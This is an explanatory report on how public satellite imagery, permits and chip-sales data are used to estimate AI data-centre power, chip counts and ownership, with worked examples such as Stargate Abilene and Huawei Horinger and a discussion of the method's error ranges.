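# Using open-source intelligence about data centres and chips to identify frontier AI developers, and its limits

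## Why large computing resources give AI developers away, and what an observer wants to know

Open-source intelligence means drawing conclusions from information that anyone can lawfully obtain or buy, such as satellite images, building permits, company filings and news. It is unrelated to open-source software. It can be used to identify frontier AI developers, the organisations that train models at or near the highest capability of the day. The search usually starts with compute, which means both the capacity of AI chips to do calculations and the amount of calculation done with them. Frontier models need so much compute that the chips fill buildings and use as much electricity as a city.

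Some frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI and Google, are publicly known. It is harder to find out how much computing power each developer has, what it is currently using that power for, and whether an organisation that has announced nothing is also developing frontier AI.

Outsiders have few ways to learn about AI developers other than by observing their computing resources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop, evaluate and deploy most advanced models. They know least about systems that companies use only internally, and the leading companies have internal systems more capable than the ones they offer the public. Companies also say little about their training data, sometimes for fair reasons such as protecting trade secrets. A data centre the size of several football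 fields is much harder to keep private than a dataset.

### What the chips do and how to count them

An AI model is essentially a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers train a model by running huge quantities of text, images or other data through it and adjusting the numbers to reduce its errors. Running the finished model, as when someone asks a chatbot to plan a trip, is called inference. Both training and inference consist mostly of simple arithmetic operations, each called a FLOP (floating-point operation), and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. The largest run known to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases on AI, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It produced Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI).

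Hardware speed is measured in FLOP/s, or operations per second. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database gives a peak of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for Nvidia's H100, for some years the standard AI chip. That peak is for the 8-bit number format, which, to the best of Epoch AI's knowledge, most frontier training runs use. Dividing the size of Grok 4's training run by this speed shows that a single H100 would need about 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or 8,000 years, so developers need many chips to train a frontier model. A hundred thousand H100s would need a month, and longer in practice, since no real run keeps every chip at its peak. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues report that pre-training, the first stage of training and the one that uses the most computation, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The chips also have to exchange results constantly, so developers usually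 put them close together.

Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert chip counts to H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would match the calculating speed of a given set of chips. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, has about 1.02 million H100e, according to Epoch AI. All the AI chips delivered worldwide by late 2025 came to roughly 15 million H100e.

IT power is the electrical power available to the computers in a data centre, excluding cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the site that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW) of IT power. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

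Inference for one user takes far less compute than training a model, but there are many users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in 2025 OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and the rest to run inference for about a billion people. A large stock of chips therefore does not prove that a company is doing a large training run, even if the company is known to train frontier models.

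### Why the chips leave traces

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for monitoring compute by comparing it with the other inputs to an AI model. Data and algorithms, like trained models, are information that people can easily copy and share. Talent matters too, but it is hard to measure. Chips are physical objects that an observer can count, their speed is listed on data sheets, and nobody else can use a chip while one customer is using it. Sastry and colleagues concluded that compute is unusually detectable and quantifiable, and that very few companies can supply it.

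Cost alone makes a large AI data centre hard to hide, because few organisations can raise the money without leaving a record in accounts, loans or the press. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Colossus, xAI's data centre in Tennessee and the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, held 200,000 chips with a hardware cost of about $7 billion. Epoch AI assumes that current sites cost about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with roughly two thirds of that going to servers and networking.

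Few companies supply advanced AI chips. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. Chip design has since become slightly less concentrated. The Epoch AI count described in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which are still few enough for an outsider to follow individually.

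Large clusters also need a lot of electricity. Sastry and colleagues calculated that a cluster of 20,000 H100s, large for its time, would consume more than 25 MW before networking, storage and cooling. New Carlisle has about forty times that much power. Power on this scale requires substations and permits, and the computers turn it into heat, so the site needs cooling equipment, which is usually visible from above. Observers also have relatively few large sites to check. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only around 140 data centres worldwide were in the class above 100 MW in 2023.

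The argument about scale has become stronger because the biggest sites are now more conspicuous. The record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026). But Sastry and colleagues listed weaknesses in the argument. An owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, though they knew of no AI supercomputer hidden this way. Developers might learn to spread training over many smaller sites, and Bengio and colleagues think that advances of this kind have already made many projects less dependent on large central facilities. Observers could also raise false alarms, because most large data centres hold ordinary servers and not AI chips. Even when observers find the right building, they still can't tell from this which models are inside it.

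### Who asks, and for what

A regulator has to know whom a rule covers. Sastry and colleagues imagine a law that requires safety measures in frontier training, which authorities could enforce with penalties only if they found out that a firm had ignored it. Some laws and proposals treat a model or its developer as frontier if training uses more than a set amount of computation, measured in FLOP. Open-source intelligence can't easily show whether a developer has crossed such a threshold, because a building offers evidence about the rate of computation (FLOP/s) rather than the total. To estimate the total, the regulator must also know how long the developer used the chips on a model and how much of their capacity it used.

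Governments that track rivals often need only national totals of computing power. In Pilz and colleagues' dataset, the United States had about 75% of AI supercomputer performance in March 2025 and China 15%. The dataset covered only 10–20% of the world total, so the exact shares are unreliable, but the missing data probably wouldn't erase so large a gap. Errors in such estimates can do harm. Sastry and colleagues recall the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when wrong estimates of Soviet missile strength created political pressure in the United States to build more missiles.

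Verifying a treaty would place the greatest demands on an observer. Barnett and Scher (2025) wrote *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI. In one of their scenarios, states hold back dangerous AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. This arrangement stays stable only if each side can detect and respond to a forbidden project within the "breakout time", the time a country needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. Barnett and Scher think visibility is likely high as long as frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips. They add that a rival would have very little evidence to find, and little time to find it, if a small amount of further training on an existing model were enough for a dangerous capability.

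Researchers and the public have more ordinary uses for the same information. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) lists investors among the intended readers, and Pilz and colleagues mention electricity grid planners.

### Coarse and high visibility

Observers want different amounts of detail. Sastry and colleagues thought that public information usually gives a rough sense of which actors are "compute-rich", meaning that they own or rent enough AI chips to train a frontier model, whether or not they use them for that. They called this method "coarse-grained" and judged it insufficient on its own for high degrees of visibility. Coarse visibility, then, means knowing which organisations could be developing frontier AI, while high visibility means knowing which organisation is training or running which model, at what scale, and soon enough to act on it.

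Coarse visibility is enough to tell whether Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, matches the largest American sites. Epoch AI estimates that it has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's newer site in Tennessee. Even if the true figure were twice that, Horinger would not match Colossus 2, though this comparison does not cover Huawei's other sites. Open-source intelligence does well on questions like this because they tolerate large errors.

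A government that wants to know whether OpenAI is training a new frontier model at Abilene this month, and how many FLOP the run has used, needs high visibility. Satellite images can't answer either question. A data centre's operator might be able to tell training from inference, because inference for customers needs constant internet traffic while training typically reads data stored on site. But the operator's network records are not public.

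Having a lot of compute also doesn't reliably identify a frontier developer. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably accounted for less than half. An observer who assumed that every large stock of chips belonged to a frontier project would be wrong about much of the world's hardware.

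### From a building to a model

Identifying a developer from a photograph of a data centre takes a series of inferences, each depending on the one before. Three of them concern organisations that are easily confused. The chip owner controls the chips, the operator runs the building, and the user is the organisation whose work the chips do. Sometimes one company fills all three roles, but often the roles are split. For example, an Epoch AI table now lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1, which xAI built, and Anthropic, a competitor, as the user. The distinction matters most for the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, own very little of the hardware they use, so a list of chip owners would miss them.

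The table follows the inferences for Abilene, one of the best-documented sites in the world, using Epoch AI's entries.

| Link | What the observer asks | Stargate Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Where is it, and is it an AI data centre? | Abilene, Texas, with a street address from public records |
| Power | How much electricity can the computers draw? | About 824 MW of IT power |
| Chips | Which chips, and how many? | About 1.02 million H100e, partly by inference |
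| Owner | Who controls the chips? | Oracle ("confident") |
| User | Whose work do they do? | OpenAI ("confident") |
| Activity | Training, inference or something else? | No entry |
| Model | Which model, and how many FLOP? | No entry |

Errors build up at each step of the estimate. Epoch AI reckons that 80% of its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Converting power into a chip count usually involves guessing the chip type. At Abilene, for instance, Epoch AI inferred a batch of Nvidia's B300 chips from the date and from slightly larger cooling units on buildings of the same design. The guess matters because chips differ in how much computing they provide per watt. For example, Epoch AI has put New Carlisle at only about 700,000 H100e on roughly 1.1 gigawatts, well below Abilene. Suppose, for illustration, that the guess adds a second error, independent of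 the first and just as large. The logarithms of independent multiplicative errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the 80% range widens from a factor of 1.4 to 1.4^√2, or about 1.6. For a site estimated at one million H100e, that range runs from about 620,000 to 1.6 million, with a one-in-five chance that the true figure lies outside it.

Adding up many sites partly cancels such errors if they are independent, but it does not fill in missing names. Of the 96 sites in Epoch AI's database, 86 have a recorded chip owner and 71 a recorded user, including entries marked "speculative". The database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. If the sites with a recorded user were of average size, they would account for about a third of global AI compute. The real share may well be higher, since large sites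 tend to be better documented, but on the central estimate it cannot exceed 46%.

The activity and the model are even harder to identify, because physical capacity only loosely limits what they could be. At peak speed, the chips at Abilene could perform as many operations in about three days as Grok 4's entire training required. They could also spend a year answering ChatGPT users without training any model.

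## From a satellite image to an estimate of computing power

Public evidence is strongest for the early steps, which are estimating a site's power and then using that to estimate its chips. Epoch AI has published its method for both, including the constants in the formulas, so outsiders can repeat the calculations. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, also works from satellite images, but it sells its model to companies instead of publishing it.

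### Finding the site

Epoch AI first hears of most data centres through company announcements, news reports, social media and other organisations' databases, and searches satellite images once it knows the town or county. Its researchers learned of Amazon data centres in Mississippi from the New York Times. They then looked through satellite images of Madison County, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings on it because they matched an Amazon site already identified in Indiana. The team also found Amazon and Microsoft sites by chance while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in a business park in New Albany, Ohio.

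The resulting list depends heavily on what people have already mentioned publicly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, written by a trained imagery analyst who had worked on Epoch AI's database, concludes that satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch. From above, a data centre's main hall is a very large building with a flat, pale roof, like many warehouses.

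What separates the two is the equipment outside the walls, and Epoch AI looks for a combination of three features:

- **Cooling equipment.** This usually stands around the building or on the roof, and appears as rectangular units with fans on top, which sometimes look like dark holes.
- **Backup generators.** These are usually diesel engines in plain rectangular boxes, lined up along the building. They have no visible fans, which distinguishes them from the cooling units.
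- **A substation.** This connects the site to the grid. In the United States it usually looks like a grey slab covered with boxes and cables. In China a building often encloses it, and only the cables show.

If an analyst sees only trucks and loading bays around the edges of a large building, it is probably a warehouse.

An image's sharpness limits what an analyst can do with it. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images in which each pixel covers about ten metres, which is enough to tell when builders cleared land or closed a roof. The Federation of American Scientists used a series of free images to show that a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, was months behind its builder's press release. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires pixels of 30 centimetres or less, so Epoch AI buys images from firms such as Airbus and Vantor. A recent high-resolution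 image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars, which is trivial for a government but not for a nonprofit with 96 sites to revisit.

### What permits add

Companies in the United States have to file documents with local authorities before they build, and many authorities publish them online. The most useful of these documents is the air-quality permit. Data centres normally need one because their diesel generators pollute the air, and the application lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. It often also includes blueprints, the number of planned buildings, the address and the owner. Owners often install enough backup generators to run the whole site, in which case the generators' total capacity is a rough estimate of the site's peak power. Epoch AI warns that this is increasingly untrue of the largest AI sites, where backup capacity can be well below peak power.

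Permits also let analysts see what is planned before construction starts, which images can't show. But builders can change their plans, as Microsoft did when it paused the second phase of its Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin in January 2025. Epoch AI's forecasts, which draw on permits and construction progress, have a mixed record. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected five sites to pass one gigawatt of total facility power during 2026, including New Carlisle in January and Prometheus in May. New Carlisle has passed one gigawatt, but Prometheus is not among the five largest sites on Epoch AI's current list. The fifth largest has 473 MW of IT power. Total power is 20–50% higher than IT power, so Prometheus can have at most about 710 MW in total, unless Epoch AI has since redrawn the site's boundaries.

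The equipment at a site can also differ from what its permits allow. Aerial photographs of Colossus in Memphis showed 35 gas turbines in April 2025, when, according to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had been offered permits for 15. An analyst who counted only the permitted turbines would have missed more than half of those on site. After residents complained, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October 2025 showed 12.

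### From cooling units to power

Cooling equipment has to be large enough to remove the heat that the chips give off, so its size indicates how much power they use. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, told 404 Media in *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the team concentrates on cooling because it wants to know the power use first and often has little other information about it.

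Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model to them. The model takes the type of unit, the number of fans, their diameter and the floor area of the unit, and returns the amount of heat that one unit can remove. Two formulas then give the power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

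The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which makes the cooling capacity somewhat larger than the power of the computers alone. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a facility's total power to its IT power. Unless it has evidence otherwise, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers such as Google and Amazon, which run efficient buildings, and 1.4 for everyone else.

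The weak point is that identical units can run at different settings, such as different fan speeds, and the analyst has to assume one. Going by manufacturers' specifications, a unit's true capacity could be twice or half the model's figure, depending on the setting.

In practice the errors have been smaller. At Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document for the same equipment lists a flow of 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's standard conversion, three gallons a minute make one "cooling tower ton", or 4,396 watts, so the permit implies 211.7 MW, less than 1% more than the model's figure. This is a good test of the step from fans to cooling capacity, but it doesn't test the next step, from cooling capacity to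 the power of the computers.

Epoch AI knows the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and describes its estimates for both as near-perfect. Where it had another reference figure, such as IT power estimated from a known number of chips, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that figure. This range makes the model look somewhat more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI had found larger errors and adjusted the model using the same reference data. Epoch AI also says that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which is probably a better guide to the error at a site that nobody has checked.

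Stargate Abilene shows how much independent sources help. Epoch AI has six estimates of the site's total facility power per building, some from direct reports and others from its own models of cooling and chips. They range from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy. If the highest estimate were correct, 147 MW would be too low by a little under a quarter, which is still within the factor of 1.4. Analysts can also examine the substations and gas turbines on the site. However, few sites are so well documented.

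Utilities can supply another check. At Colossus, the Memphis power company had published a satellite image labelling one planned substation as 150 MW. A third substation was unlabelled but roughly the same size, so the Federation of American Scientists inferred that it was also 150 MW. The utility's May 2025 announcement gives the same figure for the substation then under construction. Epoch AI's estimates for the whole site were much less precise, ranging from about 200 to 500 MW, but that range included the published figure of 300 MW.

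### Where the cooling model fails

The model works only if the analyst has identified the type of cooling correctly. When Epoch AI first analysed Microsoft's Fairwater building in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, which remove heat by letting water evaporate, and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. Epoch AI noticed the error because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size. The same mistake at a smaller scale, such as an estimate of 150 megawatts for a building that draws 90, might well look plausible and stay in a database.

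Amazon's standard data-centre building is a harder case because it lacks the most useful visual clue, obvious fans on the outside. Epoch AI leaves it outside the scope of the cooling model, although such a building can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. Amazon has used the design widely, apparently without intending to hide anything. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips draw more power per square metre, which is reasonable but applies only to new buildings.

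### From power to chips

Sometimes a company states how many chips it has installed and of what type. Epoch AI can then work out the power from the chips, which it trusts more than working from the cooling:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

The IT overhead covers other computing equipment in the building, such as networking, and Epoch AI sets it at 1.14. In most cases nobody outside knows the chips, and the calculation has to run the other way:

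Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The chip power is the rating of one AI chip alone, as listed on its data sheet. The server overhead accounts for everything else in the same server, including ordinary processors and memory. For Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a cabinet-sized server with 72 B200 chips, the two overheads multiply to about 1.74. The last step converts chips to H100-equivalents:

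H100e = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

Suppose a data centre with 100 MW of IT power is filled with B200 chips in GB200 servers, each chip rated at about 1,200 watts. With overheads, each chip accounts for 1,200 × 1.74 = 2,088 watts, so the site holds about 48,000 chips (100 million ÷ 2,088). A B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so the site has roughly 120,000 H100e, or 1,200 per megawatt.

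The arithmetic is easy, but the inputs can be wrong by a large factor. If the 100 MW in a news report is the power of the whole facility and not just its computers, a peak PUE of 1.4 cuts the estimate to about 86,000 H100e. Nvidia usually advertises speeds "with sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic and doubles the headline number. For example, the H100's data sheet lists 3.958 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which Epoch AI halves. Product names can also be ambiguous. One GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 chips, but in the industry "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually means 50,000 B200s, so a reader who counts them as superchips doubles the total.

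The largest uncertainty is which chips are in the building. Epoch AI guesses this from its estimates of which company has bought which chips and when, assuming a delay of about three months between sale and use. For a Microsoft data centre that started up by the second quarter of 2025, it assumes Nvidia's B200, and for a Google one that started up in early 2026, a mixture of Google's own TPUv6e and TPUv7 chips. This method risks circular reasoning, because some of the ownership estimates come from studying data centres. Epoch AI's figure for xAI's chips, for example, rests on its analysis of xAI's sites. Epoch AI says it uses only the independent parts of the ownership data for this step.

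Small pieces of other evidence can narrow a rough estimate. At an early stage of Colossus 2, Epoch AI concluded that 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips were running, because the gas turbines looked connected, little construction remained around them, and Elon Musk had posted about the site.

### The same power with different chips

Huawei's Horinger site shows how misleading power capacity can be as a guide to computing power. Epoch AI published a study of the site on 6 November 2026, and *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) is a condensed version. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded the northern zone as unlikely to hold powerful AI chips because its roofs have very few cooling towers. In the other two zones, they found four buildings with dense cooling and used their model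 to estimate a combined capacity of 286 MW.

Epoch AI's database entry for the site, *Huawei Horinger*, gives lower figures because Epoch AI multiplies the capacity by about 76%, the reported share of server racks in use across the surrounding development zone. This brings the four buildings down to about 216 MW, of which the three running by August 2026 account for 170 MW. Epoch AI had no occupancy figure for Huawei's own campus, so these estimates could be too high or too low.

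Cottier and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales, allowing four months between sale and use, to estimate that the site probably held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Huawei's disclosures suggest that a 910C performs at about 0.76 of an H100. The total comes to 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. As a check, Cottier and Bye calculated that the site would have about 11% of all the 910C chips sold in time to be installed by August, which is plausible for one of Huawei's main sites. But the check uses the same sales estimates that they used to infer the chip type, so it could rule out little more than an absurd answer.

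Colossus 2 has 946 MW of IT power and 1.112 million H100e. It has 5.6 times as much power as Horinger and almost 14 times as much computing capacity, or about eight times as much if Horinger's capacity is at the top of its interval. An observer who knew only that Horinger had 170 MW and assumed it was full of B200s, as in the worked example, would estimate its capacity at about 204,000 H100e, which is two and a half times Epoch AI's estimate and well above the top of its interval.

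The table lists the two sites with three others. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, which covers another site in Inner Mongolia, again assumes Huawei's 910C in its estimate.

| Site | IT power (MW) | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 221 | 123,000 | 560 |
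| Huawei Horinger | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |

The last column contains estimates, not measurements. At the two Chinese sites the chip type is a guess, so the ratio mostly reflects that guess. Epoch AI says only that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, "possibly" owns and uses the chips at the VNET site. This makes the chip count uncertain too, because the likely chip type depends on the buyer. If the chips were B200s rather than 910Cs, the same 221 MW would correspond to about 265,000 H100e.

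### Telling whether the building is running

A count of cooling units gives a site's capacity, whether or not that capacity is in use. Epoch AI estimates that average power consumption at the sites it covers is typically 60–80% of capacity. The share can be much lower during the months when servers are being installed.

Ordinary photographs can show signs that a data centre is operating. At Horinger, one image showed what looked like condensed water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear because the satellite's camera records different colours at slightly different moments and the blades move in between. Cars parked in front of a building and the absence of cranes were further signs. Epoch AI used these signs to estimate that the first building began operating in June 2025, the second in May 2026 and the third in August 2026. These are the dates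 of the images in which the signs appeared, so the buildings may have started earlier.

Thermal images, which record heat instead of visible light, show more directly whether a data centre is operating. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal footage from drones to learn when a data centre has started up. The British company SatVu offers thermal images taken from orbit, and launched its HotSat-2 satellite on 30 March 2026. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that the company's images, with 3.5-metre pixels, can show when cooling systems first come on, whether an entire campus is live or only one building, and which parts of a substation are under load. If this works as described, an observer could exclude halls that are still empty from a capacity estimate, and could detect when a company had announced a start date earlier than the real one.

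SatVu sells thermal imagery, and its article gives no error rates. Thermal images are too coarse to replace sharp ordinary ones, since a large cooling fan would cover only a pixel or two. They also don't show what the computers are doing. SatVu's own example is a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, which has substations under load and equipment that gives off heat, as an AI data centre would. The Federation of American Scientists treats thermal imagery as a subject for future research, which seems about right until somebody compares such images with the metered power of known data centres.

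### When permits are missing or imagery is withheld

Abilene is easy to study partly because it is in Texas. Rules on publishing permits differ between local governments in the United States and far more between countries. Without permits, an observer loses most of the information about future construction and one of the main checks on the cooling model. Other records may take their place. For Horinger, Epoch AI found a local government notice that one building had passed its completion filing around 23 September 2026. Epoch AI allowed three more months for fitting servers and estimated that operation would start on 22 December, but the building could sit half-empty well into 2027 without anyone outside knowing.

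The supply of images can be interrupted. Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* points out that commercial satellite firms have no obligation to release their pictures promptly. The day after the war between the United States, Israel and Iran began in 2026, Planet Labs, a Californian firm with about 200 satellites, was sending journalists pictures of the air strikes. Soon afterwards it put a 14-day delay on images of the region. Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters that on 4 April Planet told customers it would withhold images of Iran and the conflict region indefinitely, at the request of the US government, which had asked all imagery providers to do the same. According to Ynetnews' *Planet Labs halts Iran war imagery indefinitely*, the hold also covered pictures taken since 9 March.

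Vantor, one of the firms that sell images to Epoch AI, also limited access. It denied acting on a government request, according to *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Both companies have large contracts with the US government, so the government may not need to issue an order to get them to restrict images.

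The restrictions have loosened and tightened since. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in July that Planet was restoring its Middle East imagery. In October, Apollo Mapping, a reseller that has supplied Epoch AI with images of Abilene, told customers in *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* that the no-go zones for high-resolution images had shrunk a good deal, and that over the previous six months they had included some places in Europe and North America. By the end of November the US government was again pressing satellite companies, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026). The Israeli site NEWSru.co.il, in *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026), summarised a New York Times report that the House intelligence committee had asked for a plan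 to regulate the whole industry. The article also reports an official's objection that China could easily supply images of places American firms leave out.

These restrictions were unrelated to data centres, but the Gulf is one of the regions where companies are building them. A two-week delay hardly matters to someone following a two-year project. An indefinite hold matters more, and free images only partly make up for it. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) describes how the Washington Post documented damage at 15 American military sites in the Gulf. Its reporters found 128 satellite pictures published by Iranian state-affiliated media and checked 109 of them against Sentinel-2 images. Those images are detailed enough to confirm that a building has been destroyed, but not for the cooling model, because even Omaha's 5.5-metre fans are smaller than a Sentinel-2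 pixel. An observer limited to free images could follow the construction of a data centre in the Gulf but would have little basis for estimating its power.

### How much of the world's compute the method covers

Epoch AI's database covered 13 sites when it launched in November 2025, all in the United States. These sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100e delivered worldwide, a share Epoch AI put at about 15%. The database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the worldwide total by 16 September 2026, and 96 sites and 46% by 3 December.

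That last figure has a wide interval, from 30% to 79%, because it is a ratio of two estimates. The estimate of computing capacity at the sites is subject to all the errors described above, and the world total comes from a separate estimate of chip sales. The central figure tripled in a year, but most of the gain came before September. The next ten sites added only about two percentage points, presumably in part because the world's stock of chips was also growing.

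Epoch AI omits some of the remainder by choice. It mostly leaves out data centres that began operating before 2024, although their chips count towards the world total. It also prioritises the largest sites, with a lower threshold outside the United States to make the list less dominated by American sites. Data centres below 100 MW are a more serious gap. Epoch AI acknowledges that there are many of them and that together they could hold a significant amount of compute. They are less likely to make the news, and some occupy existing commercial buildings that show none of the usual signs of a data centre. A 50 MW site of this kind, filled with B200s, would hold about 60,000 H100e, around three quarters of what Epoch AI estimates for Horinger.

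## Working out who owns the chips from sales and accounts

A search for data centres counts only the chips in buildings that somebody has found. The alternative is to estimate how many chips the chipmakers have sold and work out who bought them. This also counts chips in small or anonymous data centres, because every sale adds to the chipmaker's revenue wherever the chip ends up. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) describes the main public attempt, which consists of a January 2026 dataset on chip sales and an April 2026 dataset on chip owners.

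### From revenue to chips

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter, but not how many chips it sold. Epoch AI therefore estimates the number for each model:

Number of chips = revenue from the model ÷ average price of the model

Nvidia doesn't consistently publish revenue by chip model, so Epoch AI estimates the split from executives' comments when they present quarterly results. Prices come from reports by the press and financial analysts, which put an H100 anywhere from $20,000 to $40,000. The range is wide partly because some reports include a share of the server's price. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue up to October 2025 to the Hopper generation, mainly the H100 and H200. That comes to 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or about 5 million at $25,000.

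Nvidia has provided one good check on Epoch AI's estimates. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that by October 2025 it had shipped 4 million Hoppers and 3 million of the next generation, Blackwell, excluding China. (His slide gave 6 million Blackwells because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately.) Epoch AI estimates 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. The Hopper figures are close partly because Epoch AI adjusted its assumptions. When it fixed a programming error that had made its prices too high, its Hopper count rose above Nvidia's, and it then raised its price assumptions to bring the count back down. The 15% shortfall in Blackwells is probably a better guide to the method's accuracy. Each Blackwell is equivalent to about 2.5 H100e, so the shortfall of 460,000 chips amounts to about 1.15 million H100e.

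Huawei publishes less, and Epoch AI relies on outside analysts for Huawei's sales figures, which differ widely. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected 653,000 of the newer 910C chips and 152,000 of the older 910B, while the brokerage Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. Epoch AI mostly follows SemiAnalysis, whose work is more detailed, and arrives at 530,000 H100e with a 90% interval from 450,000 to 620,000. With the same conversion rates, Bernstein's numbers would give about 390,000, below that interval. The interval therefore looks too narrow, and so does the range on any estimate for a Huawei data centre that relies on these sales figures.

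The last step is to convert the chips to H100e. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100e, and one of Amazon's Trainium2 chips as about two thirds. Epoch AI notes that the conversion is most accurate for training, where calculating speed is usually the limit. Inference often depends more on memory. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew nearly twice as much as 8-bit compute, which grew 2.6-fold. So H100e increasingly understates how much work newer chips can do for users, though it remains a reasonable unit for judging who could train a frontier model.

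### Google's and Amazon's own chips

Google and Amazon design AI chips for their own data centres and rent them out through their clouds. Neither company sold its chips until 2026, so before then analysts could not estimate how many there were by dividing sales revenue by market price.

For Google there is a way round this, because it buys its TPUs from Broadcom, a chip company that turns Google's designs into finished products and does report revenue. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025. Its executives said that custom processors made up about 65% of this, or $13 billion, and Google probably accounted for about $12 billion of that. Epoch AI then estimates what each TPU costs Broadcom to make and adds Broadcom's profit:

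Price = production cost ÷ (1 − profit margin)

A chip that costs Broadcom $5,000 would sell for $10,000 at a 50% margin and about $14,300 at a 65% margin, and Epoch AI considers both margins plausible. The same revenue would therefore mean 43% more chips at the lower margin. The estimates also depend on the mix of chip generations. In January 2026 Epoch AI revised its assumptions after talking to experts, mostly to reflect faster switches to newer TPUs. The revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5% and their estimated computing capacity by 36%.

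Amazon's chips are harder to count, because its own subsidiary Annapurna Labs designs them and no outside company reports revenue that would reveal the volume. Epoch AI uses Amazon's statement in February 2026 that over 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed". "Landed" could mean delivered or running, and Epoch AI thinks this ambiguity might add an error of about 10%. Epoch AI leaves out the newer Trainium3 for lack of evidence.

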